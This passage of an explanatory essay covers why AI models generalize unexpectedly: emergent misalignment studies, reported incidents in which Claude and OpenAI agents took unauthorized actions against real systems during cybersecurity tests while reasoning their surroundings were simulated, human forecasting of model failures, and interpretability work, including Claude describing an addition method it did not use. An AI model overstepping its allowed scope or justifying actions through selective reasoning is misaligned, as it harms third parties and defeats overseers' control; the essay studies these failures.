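Experiments on models' activations support the idea of a shared character. As Betley and colleagues describe it, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of OpenAI's models, found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. Nadaf looked for something similar in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful finetuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how its activations differed. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences lay largely along the same few directions.

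Nadaf then removed those directions throughout finetuning. If the columns of V are the directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, each list of activations h becomes

h − V Vᵀ h

Removing the directions reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers harmful. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. The experiment therefore links the directions to misalignment but doesn't provide a way to teach the narrow behaviour without the misalignment.

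Nadaf's results on intent give less support to the first explanation. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. But after training, models given the educational version produced harmful answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the others. These results come from one fairly small model with low rates of harmful answers, so they don't refute the result for GPT-4o, but they suggest that the effect of intent varies between models.

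In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of bad character and bad information separately. They finetuned two models on answers about health, careers and car maintenance written in an openly evil style, and compared them with models trained on incorrect advice. The evil style spread to other subjects and left general knowledge almost intact, while incorrect advice reduced general knowledge and caused almost no misalignment. It's not very surprising that openly evil examples produce more evil answers. But other researchers have caused misalignment in up to 40% of answers using bad advice in a normal tone.

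Some of the effect may be forgetting, since further training on almost anything may partly overwrite a model's earlier safety training. When Zhang and colleagues finetuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website, the answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still unresolved because researchers have tested the explanations on different models and datasets.

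### Agents that acted outside their tests

By 2026, language models were working as agents for hours at a time, so they had more chances to encounter situations their training hadn't covered. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that involved breaking into a fictional company. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

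Unlike the agent in CoinRun, the models kept pursuing the goal they had been given, but restraint in how they pursued it did not carry over. The two problems Anthropic identified were recklessness and *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It correctly recognized that the exercise was artificial, but kept calling its surroundings simulated after it reached the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to other copies of the model, they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in its written reasoning in only about 1% of its steps. So the model could tell the difference but rarely did so during a long task.

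Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so assuming that a situation was simulated would usually have been correct during training. Anthropic suggests that this may bias models towards the same assumption whenever they are uncertain, although it found no single root cause.

A mistaken belief doesn't explain everything, though. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might be real but was about as likely to carry on. It abandoned the real target only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate case, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which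 Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions although the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Instructions became less effective surprisingly quickly. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

In one incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and contrary to the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. A person who understood why manipulating people was off limits would probably have seen that the other actions were too. Pachocki's account is short and doesn't describe how training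 had covered each kind of action, so it isn't clear whether the agents had learned a general principle and applied it unevenly, or had learned only a specific prohibition.

Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of that attack. None of its ordinary models carried it out, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. Learning to cheat on training tasks, like learning to write insecure code, seems to change how a model behaves beyond those tasks.

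### How far good behaviour spreads

These failures stand out because most taught behaviour does carry over. People ask chatbots many kinds of questions that no developer anticipated, and usually get relevant, harmless answers. Pachocki calls rewarding good behaviour during training "very effective in the average case" but brittle, because it depends on how many situations the training covers. The incidents were also rare. Anthropic found the first three in a review of 141,006 test runs, and the fourth in transcripts that this review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because few of the runs would have put the model in a similar situation.

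Better training also helped in situations it didn't specifically cover. Anthropic had some training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for stopping. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers this a mistake. The researchers compared the final model with a copy given more training of this kind. On new scenarios, scored for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the final model about 4.1.

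The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2 on a similar test, even though Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained them. They still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs of a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. That test deliberately provoked bad behaviour, and the newer models were right when they said their surroundings were simulated.

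Training a model to behave well in one narrow area can also improve its behaviour in others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a 7-billion-weight model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. They finetuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good responses to harmful requests of a single kind, either harassment or illegal activity. The copies became safer across a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds the researchers had filtered out of the training data, such as requests about weapons for one of the copies trained on harassment.

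This is encouraging, but declining a harmful request is a fairly simple behaviour, and the original model had a lot of room to improve. Good data also doesn't always help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training that already behaved badly 7% of the time. Training on good datasets made it less misaligned or left it about the same, but training on some harmless text written by people made it behave badly up to three times as often, in the same few areas where it had already been slightly misaligned.

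How well good behaviour carries over to new situations may also depend on how developers describe it. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote their training answers according to four sets of principles. Three came from ethical theories that focus on consequences, duties or virtues, and the fourth was to serve humanity and accept human authority. All four improved safety beyond the category of requests used in training. But their ranking changed when the researchers trained on one category instead of many, so the principles that work best on familiar kinds of requests may not carry over best to new ones.

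## How well do people predict where a model will fail?

The failures in the previous section surprised people who work on AI, but ordinary users also have to judge, after seeing a model answer a few questions well, what else to trust it with. Such guesses are fairly reliable when made about people, because a student who can do calculus can nearly always add. They are less reliable when made about language models, which can solve hard problems and then fail at something that looks much easier.

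### How people generalize from a few answers

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) defines the *human generalization function*, b(x | x′, f), as a person's estimate, after seeing model f's answer to question x′, of how likely f is to answer another question, x, correctly.

In an online survey, participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The survey didn't name the model.

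For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't affect people's estimate for the other, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples in all. On new pairs, BERT scored 0.81 at telling those that changed people's estimates from those that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People's generalizations are therefore fairly consistent.

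People mostly generalized between subjects that seemed related. A wrong answer in chemistry affected what they expected on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom didn't affect what they expected in arithmetic. Errors also mattered more than successes. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate, and a 32% chance for a right answer. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers had trained BERT largely on pairs chosen to change people's minds. Errors on easy questions seemed especially informative. A right answer to a simple question about colours did little to change how well people expected the model to do in chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change it.

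### How a better model can serve its users worse

Suppose one model answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. A second model gets all of arithmetic and multivariable calculus right but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question.

A user of the first model soon finds that it can only do arithmetic, gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. A user of the second model sees it succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, and concludes that it knows all of mathematics. This user gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds and gets 200 right answers out of 300, or 67%.

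The second user still has more right answers, so which user is better off depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong answer subtracts c points, the first user ends up with 100 points and the second with 200 − 100c. The second user does worse whenever c is greater than 1.

An ordinary test can't detect this problem because every model gets the same questions. Vafa and colleagues propose to measure

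Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of questions x among those that people choose to give model f, and t is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A better model can have a lower total if people give it the wrong questions.

They then compared eight real models. For each pair of questions, let y be 1 if the model gets the second question right and 0 otherwise, and let b be people's estimate that it will. The score is the average of

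y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

divided by the highest value it could have. A larger α puts more weight on questions the model gets wrong, and corresponds to a user who relies on a model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). The table shows four of the models, and higher scores are better.

| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 90% | User needs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
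| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when the penalty for errors was small and worst when it was very large. This is probably because people who see more right answers become more optimistic, including about questions the model still gets wrong.

However, the reversal is tiny. At the 99% level, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people would have given those questions a little over a 60% chance of being answered correctly. The comparison also used only 500 sampled pairs, and its estimates came from BERT rather than from people. So a better model can clearly be worse for its users, but there is only weak evidence that GPT-4 was.

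People seem to judge other people more accurately than they judge models. In a smaller survey on chemistry and logic questions, participants didn't know whether each answer came from a person or a model. The more confident they were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person did. For models, their confidence was less clearly related to the results.

### Judging a model by what people find hard

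One reason for these errors is that people assume that what is hard for them is also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. Its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got that problem right. Yet participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder, and their estimates fell with difficulty about half as steeply as they did for a randomly chosen person.

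In a second experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should solve a problem, and saw the result each time. On the easy problems, people were right 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On the hard ones, people were right 23% of the time and the AI again 66%. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. With ten problems of each kind, that would get 14.4 of the 20 right on average, while giving everything to the AI would get 13.2.

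After 60 choices, 34% of participants still gave everything to the AI if it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% if the researchers described it as a "black box". More participants found the best policy with the black box (73%) than with the chatbot (55%). Only 117 people took part, but the result suggests that making an AI seem human encourages people to judge it as they would a person.

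The same habit can make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some mistakes by a usually helpful chatbot that gives parenting advice. These answers were all equally useless, but some were stranger than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than a recommendation for baby food. Of the participants who saw stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more understandable ones.

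People also seem to expect a model to make the choices they would make. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Easy failures and hard successes

Researchers often call the abilities of AI systems *jagged*, meaning that a system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that seems similar or easier. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were adding numbers, solving anagrams, answering questions about geography and science, and editing text.

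The models made more mistakes on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But hardly any questions were so easy that the models reliably got them right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and still made mistakes on some of the easiest. The newer models also gave plausible wrong answers where older ones had often failed to give any answer. People checking the answers frequently accepted wrong ones.

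The study did not include *reasoning models*, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. These models solve far more problems, but early ones showed some of the same unevenness. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere changed well-known puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Reasoning models did very well on the original puzzles but tended to fail on the trivial versions, apparently because they had memorized the originals. A person would probably expect anyone who can solve the hard version to solve the easy one.

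Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to code a web page for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but they couldn't reliably complete the task in one attempt, most often because they included impossible positions. The code already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. The researchers expected newer models to fix this particular problem.

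They suggest that such gaps come from the training data, which contain what people write but rarely the thinking behind it, such as noticing their own mistakes. That could explain why a model can write excellent code without checking what the code is for. This is still a proposal, and the researchers recommend collecting new kinds of data to test it.

Knowing where one model fails may not help much in predicting where another will. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on questions whose obvious answer ignores some everyday fact, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed. The models failed on different questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual pattern of failures, and the five least similar pairs of models all included it. How naturally a question read was almost uncorrelated with its difficulty for the models (−0.06).

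### Do newer models find the same things hard as people?

Some recent studies suggest that how hard people find a problem predicts the failures of reasoning models better than it predicted those of GPT-3.5. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems that ask for the most plausible explanation of something. The share of models that solved each problem had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who solved it. People got 84.6% right on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, but only 48.7% on those that at least three quarters failed.

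*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found weaker agreement between models and people on computer code deliberately made hard to read. The correlation with human accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47 for four small reasoning models, and close to zero for models tuned to write code or follow instructions. Learning to reason in steps may therefore make a model's difficulties more like a person's.

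But more reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model, on problems from a school mathematics competition. They trained a *probe*, a simple formula that uses the model's activations before it has written anything to predict whether it will solve a problem. The correlation between the probe's predicted difficulty and the difficulty for students was about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting and about 0.45 at the highest.

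The method may explain part of this drop. The probe became less accurate as the model reasoned more, and a model that solves nearly every problem leaves few failures to compare with people's. But at every setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. The activations therefore contain information about the model's weak points that a student's results can't provide.

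Based on these results, how hard a problem is for people is a reasonable first guess at how hard it is for a reasoning model, but only a rough one, since even a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation between problems. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which compares models with human error rates on a nationwide exam, found that agreement with people differs between model families, and that extra reasoning changes both how many problems a model solves and which ones.

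### Can experts forecast the effects of training?

Emergent misalignment surprised even the AI experts in the survey that Turner and colleagues mention. This was a serious failure of prediction because it concerned a basic question about what finetuning does. But one surprising result doesn't show how often experts are wrong, since researchers have more reason to run a survey about a result that surprised them. Measuring the experts' error rate would take many forecasts, including some about finetuning that turned out to be harmless.

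*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, although all the forecasters it compares are computer programs. The test has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 finetuning datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether finetuning a certain model on a certain dataset will make a certain behaviour more common, by an amount that is statistically significant and larger than harmless finetuning causes in that model. The researchers held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test, in which the answer was yes in about 22% of cases.

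Seventeen leading language models were poor forecasters, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right about half the time on a set with equal numbers of yes and no answers. Models scored 0.45 when they predicted the effects of their own finetuning.

A more structured method did much better. A language model first inspected the dataset, and a simple formula then combined four numbers:

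- how often the behaviour had appeared after other finetuning runs
- how consistently the dataset encourages that behaviour
- how strongly the dataset encourages bad behaviour of any kind
- how often the model already behaves that way.

This method scored 0.80. Its probabilities had an average squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting 22%. The formula relied far more on the third number than on the second. This fits the evidence that training on one kind of bad behaviour can encourage others. People may miss this effect when they look only at the subject of the training data.

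When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four numbers, it scored 0.785, although its probabilities were less accurate. So its main difficulty was apparently identifying what to look for in the data. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's own activations on test questions before finetuning could also help predict how badly it would answer them afterwards.

This is progress, but each bad behaviour in the test is named in advance, whereas emergent misalignment was surprising partly because hardly anyone had thought to look for it. The test also uses small datasets and measures behaviour by multiple-choice answers. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, models usually gave better multiple-choice answers, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

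In other sciences, experts can be poor at predicting results and still know which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right only about 20% of the time, but their accuracy rose from about 5% for the results they considered least predictable to about 80% for those they considered most predictable. Language models had similar overall accuracy, between 14% and 26%, but were no more accurate when they were more confident. If AI safety researchers can also tell which of their predictions are unreliable, they can test those first.

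### Can better measures make failures predictable?

People's expectations improve with experience. In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, most participants eventually found the best way to divide the problems between people and the AI. But learning was unusually easy because they saw the result of every choice, the problems came in two clearly marked groups, and the AI never changed. Real users often don't notice errors, and the model they have learned about may soon be replaced. An older experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people continued to expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

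A more promising approach is to measure what makes a task hard for a model. Length is one simple factor. If a task has n steps and a model completes each with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. For example, a model that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

A headline figure for task length can also mislead. Anthropic's Mythos can complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. But according to Mineault and colleagues, the tasks that recent models complete 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time, which for Mythos is only about three hours.

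Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study of easy failures, has since worked on a more general method. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject or understanding other people's minds. A language model follows written instructions to rate each question on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers estimate the ability of the model being tested on the same scales, using its answers to thousands of rated questions.

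Suppose there are only four scales, and a model's abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. A question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 is easy for the model on three scales, but the second demand is well above its ability, so it will probably fail. This failure can look strange to someone who is strong on the second scale, because they would hardly notice that demand and might think the question was easy.

Zhou and Pacchiardi's team tested the method on 15 models and 63 tasks. A program that used the ratings predicted success on individual questions better than programs that worked directly from the text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the scales have no upper limit, so the method should also work for stronger models.

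Some apparently jagged failures may therefore be predictable once people stop ranking tasks by how hard they seem. But the method works only for demands that the scales measure. Repeating " SolidGoldMagikarp" takes almost no reasoning or knowledge, so ratings for those abilities would not predict the failures that Rumbelow and Watkins found.

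## What do a network's internal computations reveal about its behaviour on new inputs?

Land and Bartolo identified likely glitch tokens from a model's weights before seeing the model fail on them. Many researchers hope that looking inside networks will reveal other unexpected behaviour in advance. This has worked for some small networks, and researchers have traced parts of how Claude adds numbers and distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. But researchers fit their tools for large models to familiar data, and these tools are often less accurate on other data.

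### Why having the weights is not enough

Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on an input and see the output, but this only tells them about the inputs they try. To predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has thought of, they need a shorter description of what the network does. The weights don't provide one, and a large language model has billions of them, all unlabelled. Pachocki calls such systems "grown more than designed" and compares studying them to neuroscience.

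Each layer of a network is made up of *neurons*, units that each output one number. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply label one neuron "rabbits" and another "poetry". The likely cause is superposition, in which a network packs many features into fewer dimensions. Superposition may also help to explain adversarial examples.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Feature A sets the neurons to 1 and 0, feature B to −0.5 and 0.87, and feature C to −0.5 and −0.87. If the first neuron outputs −0.5, either B or C could be active, and the sign of the second neuron's output shows which. A real model has far more neurons and may represent millions of features, and nobody has a list of their directions.

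### A network that adds by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains almost completely how a small trained transformer does modular addition. In modular addition, the count starts again from zero on reaching a fixed number p, like the hours on a clock. If p is 113, then 70 + 60 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. The network receives each number as a token, so nothing in the input shows that 70 is larger than 60.

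There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers when p is 113. In a typical version of the experiment, such as the one in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), the network trains on about 3,830 of them and is tested on the other 8,939. At first it memorizes the training pairs and does badly on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the test pairs rises suddenly, which researchers call *grokking*.

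By then the network has learned to treat each number as an angle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) lays out the steps. For a number a, the network's embedding supplies the cosine and sine of wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The later layers then combine the two inputs by the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

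Finally, each possible answer c gets a logit that depends on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

For 70 + 60 with k = 1, each unit is a turn of about 3.19 degrees, so 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2 degrees. These add up to 414.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 54.2 degrees, the angle for 17. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because going past a full turn has the same effect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the "circle-wrapping trick".

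With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer 17, which would score 1. The network therefore uses several values of k. At k = 40, for example, 18 is 127 degrees from the right direction and scores −0.61. Adding the two scores gives 2 for 17 and 0.39 for 18.

Nanda's group found this method in the weights and activations, and confirmed it by removing chosen frequencies and measuring the effect. They also found that the circuit had grown gradually. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized answers at first interfered with the general method, and that accuracy jumped only while training was removing them. Measurements of the circuit gave a warning of the jump that test accuracy alone did not.

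The mechanism explains why the network correctly adds thousands of pairs that were absent from its training data. But the network should fail on numbers that were absent altogether, because it learns the angle for each number separately. If 57 never appeared as an input in training, its embedding would hold no useful angle, much like a glitch token's, and sums with 57 would go wrong.

Networks trained on the same task may use different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that in 2023 Zhong and colleagues found an alternative to the "clock" method above and named it "pizza". Some networks used more than one method in parallel.

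Researchers can also miss a simple mechanism by looking for it in the wrong form. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with a transform suited to multiplication and found that they had turned multiplication into addition. If we keep only remainders after dividing by 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, where 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 5. The networks add the exponents on a circle, just as other networks add ordinary numbers.

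### Tracing the steps in a large model

For large models, researchers need automatic help to find the features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations h from a few features at a time:

h ≈ Σ aᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and aᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training keeps the error small and penalizes active features, so nearly all the aᵢ are zero on any one input. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

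Knowing which features are active doesn't show how they affect each other. To find that out, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a related tool that reproduces what a transformer's feed-forward layers do, using features in place of neurons. For a given prompt, the direct influence of feature s on a later feature t is then

aₛ · wₛₜ

where wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. An *attribution graph* is a map of the most important of these influences, from the words of the prompt to the model's output. Anything the features fail to reproduce appears in the graph as an unexplained error. The graphs also leave out how the model decides which earlier tokens to draw on, which is sometimes the most interesting part.

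In tests on an 18-layer research model, the substitute gave the same most likely next token as the original in only about half of a set of fairly difficult cases. Even when the answers match, the substitute may reach them by different steps. Ameisen's group therefore treats each graph as a hypothesis and tests it by changing features in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had combined two facts, although the graph also contained a direct connection from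 Dallas to Austin.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers using several paths at once. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path relies on features for particular pairs of digits, like entries in a memorized table. There is a mathematical reason for this. Before its threshold, a feature that reads both numbers directly has a strength of the form g(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), so

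g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It can't detect "the sum is 5" directly, so the model needs an intermediate step.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the sum the right size. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91. The same logic would give 92, so the account is incomplete.

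When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph showed the same parallel paths as before and no sign of that procedure. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition in a different way from how it learned to add. Its explanations imitate those that people write, and training on them doesn't give the model access to its own calculations.

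The school method that Claude described works for numbers of any length, one column at a time. The traced mechanism combines a rough size with a last digit, which is enough to determine a two-digit sum but leaves most of the middle digits of a ten-digit sum undetermined. Someone who believed this explanation of the school method might therefore expect Claude to handle long sums more easily than the traced mechanism suggests. However, the researchers traced only short sums, and a model that writes out its working could carry digits on the page.

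The mechanism carried over to unfamiliar settings. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a list of scientific references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. Swapping in the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, so the model had learned a piece of arithmetic that it could use well beyond addition exercises.

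### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Before a language model is finetuned into a chatbot, its training rewards guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", although Batkin isn't a known athlete. But when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it answered that it couldn't find a record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues found that features for being unable to answer are active by default whenever a user asks the model a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen these default features. If the name is well known, as with the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress the default features and the model answers. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names and answers in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

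This helps explain a common kind of made-up answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write, but it declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on the team. Karpathy's name weakly activated the features for known names, even though the model couldn't recall a paper by him. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model eventually declined the Karpathy question too.

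If the account is right, half-familiar names are riskier than completely unfamiliar ones, even among names nobody has tested, because recognizing a name can switch off the model's default of declining to answer without supplying an answer. But activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so other parts of the model must also affect whether it declines.

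These are some of the best results. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even on those it captures only a small part of what the model does.

### Turning activations into sentences

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it. The newer method that it introduces produces ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model as a pair. One, the *verbalizer*, receives the activations h at a single token and writes a short description z. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average of

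‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

so a description does well if it preserves the information in h. The pairs in the study recovered between 60% and 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in this formula requires readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of passages and then discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from normal language.

Researchers can test whether a model uses what the descriptions mention by editing one and checking whether the model's output changes. Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed a couplet about a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, passed both versions to the reconstructor, and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activations. The second line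 then usually ended in "mouse" or "house", but the edit fully worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

The verbalizer's descriptions can also be wrong, and they often include made-up details. For example, a description may name a particular historical source when the text only concerns the same dynasty. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore use the descriptions to suggest explanations, which they check in other ways.

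This method helped explain a failure in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model wrote any of it, and sometimes before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples where someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The method explained the failure only after people had seen it, which is easier than predicting it.

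The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens of description for each token it processes, which takes so much compute that researchers can apply it only to selected parts of long transcripts.

### Do explanations hold up on unfamiliar inputs?

Some experiments support the idea that finding a network's mechanism can help us predict its behaviour outside the training distribution. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers on patterns such as ABB. After seeing "cat dog dog", for instance, a model would have to complete "sun moon" with "moon". If the example followed ABA instead, the right answer would be "sun".

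To test whether a model represented the pattern itself, they took the average activations for each pattern at the example's last token, ê_ABA and ê_ABB, and replaced a prompt's activations z with

z − ê_ABA + ê_ABB

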